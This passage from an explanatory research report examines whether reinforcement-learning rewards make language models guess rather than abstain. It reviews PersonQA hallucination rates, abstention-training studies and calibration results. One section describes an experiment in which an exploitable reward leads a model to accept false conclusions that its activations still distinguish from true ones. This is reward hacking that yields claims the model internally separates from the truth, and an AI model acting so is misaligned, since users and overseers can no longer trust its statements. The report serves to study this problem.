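RLCR does not by itself reduce hallucinations. The model still answers every question and gets 38% of HotpotQA questions wrong, about as many as after ordinary training. Errors fall only if the system withholds answers with low stated confidence. That confidence separates right from wrong answers imperfectly, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA. The ordinarily trained model's word probabilities did slightly better, at 0.72, so Damani and colleagues may have taught the model to report a signal it already had. On the other six datasets, however, stated confidence did better, at 0.68 compared with 0.60 for word probabilities.

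### Reinforcement learning that increases guessing

If rewarding only correctness encourages guessing, models trained that way should abstain less. The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* (2025), which gives results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts. o1 answered 47% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 16%. Its successor o3 answered 59% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 33%. The smaller o4-mini answered 36% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 48%.

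If both rates are shares of all questions, o1 abstained on 37% of them and o3 on 8%, and about two fifths of o3's additional answers were right. This fits OpenAI's observation that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false. OpenAI expected o4-mini's result because smaller models know less, but said it needed more research to explain the difference between o1 and o3.

These figures are weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused the change. OpenAI used it to train all three models, which probably differ in many other ways. Outsiders also can't inspect the PersonQA test, about which OpenAI did not appear to have published further details when the card came out in April 2025 (Willison, 2025). A model trained with reinforcement learning can also abstain often, as OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA a few months later.

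Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open-weight models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Before and after training, they tested the models on unanswerable problems, such as one that asks how many words a speech should have but leaves out how long it lasts. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. Abstention fell in all four models. On one set of these problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards.

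The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded abstention on those. The same model now abstained on 85% of the unanswerable test problems. Its accuracy on ordinary school mathematics was 85%, compared with 90% after training without unanswerable problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model that had almost never abstained, barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set. This could be the same difficulty that Granite had on MATH.

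This reward teaches a model to recognize defective questions more than gaps in its knowledge. On an answerable problem, abstaining still gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so the model should abstain only when the question is more likely to be unanswerable than the model's answer is to be right. A question about an obscure person's birthday has an answer, so this reward would still encourage the model to guess.

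Bottman and Oblomkov show most directly that a reward can produce false claims. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. They rewarded the model for claiming that the conclusion followed, even without a proof. They rewarded it for claiming that the conclusion didn't follow only if it gave a valid list of everything that did. Before this training, the model correctly rejected 99% of the false conclusions. When the reward for a valid rejection was 1.39 times the reward for an unproved claim, that share fell early in training but then recovered to at least 94%. When it was only 1.04 times as large, the model ended up accepting nearly all the false conclusions.

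After the training, the model could still tell true conclusions from false ones. A classifier that the researchers had fitted to its activations before the training still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. Bottman and Oblomkov designed the reward to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what a flawed reward can do but does not measure how often developers use one.

### New subjects and long answers

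Abstention carries over to new questions, but the model loses more right answers on them. Wei and colleagues trained their models only on CRAG and tested them on three other sets of factual questions. With documents, Llama's wrong answers on these sets averaged 19% with the three-way reward, compared with 50% with the two-way reward. Its right answers averaged 40%, compared with just under 50%, a loss of 9 points where the loss on CRAG was 4. On school mathematics, Llama trained with the three-way reward abstained on only 2.7% of problems and answered slightly more of them correctly than before training, so it had not learned to abstain on everything.

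In the mathematics study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with unanswerable problems and then abstained on 99% of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model recognizes the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so the model might also have declined factual questions it could answer.

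None of these experiments shows that the fix works for long answers, where a single reward for the whole answer would be crude. If a biography contains 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 36%. If one error makes the whole answer count as wrong, a model with a 50% confidence threshold should decline to write the biography, even though 19 of the 20 claims would be true on average. A better reward would score each claim separately and let the model leave out the doubtful ones, but that requires a checker that can verify every claim.

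### Why a working fix does not identify the cause

The two trained versions of Llama differed only in the reward for abstaining. When answering CRAG questions from memory, one abstained on 45% of them and the other always answered. This is strong evidence that rewards affect whether a model guesses, at least for short answers from small models. It doesn't show that an earlier reward caused the wrong answers, because a penalty for errors favors withholding a doubtful answer whether the doubt comes from a missing fact, failed recall or an ambiguous document.

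Many of the errors existed before the researchers' training began. Llama answered 44.5% of the CRAG questions wrongly from memory before that training and 57.2% after training with the two-way reward, mostly because it gave wrong answers where it had previously abstained. Meta had already post-trained this model, and the rewards it used may have encouraged guessing. Damani and colleagues started from a base Qwen model, which was already badly overconfident. Reward training is unlikely to have caused that overconfidence, although Qwen's pretraining text may have included chatbot-style answers.

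The missing experiment for a commercial assistant would repeat its post-training from the same base model and change only the reward for abstaining. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the base model, the original training data or the original rewards.
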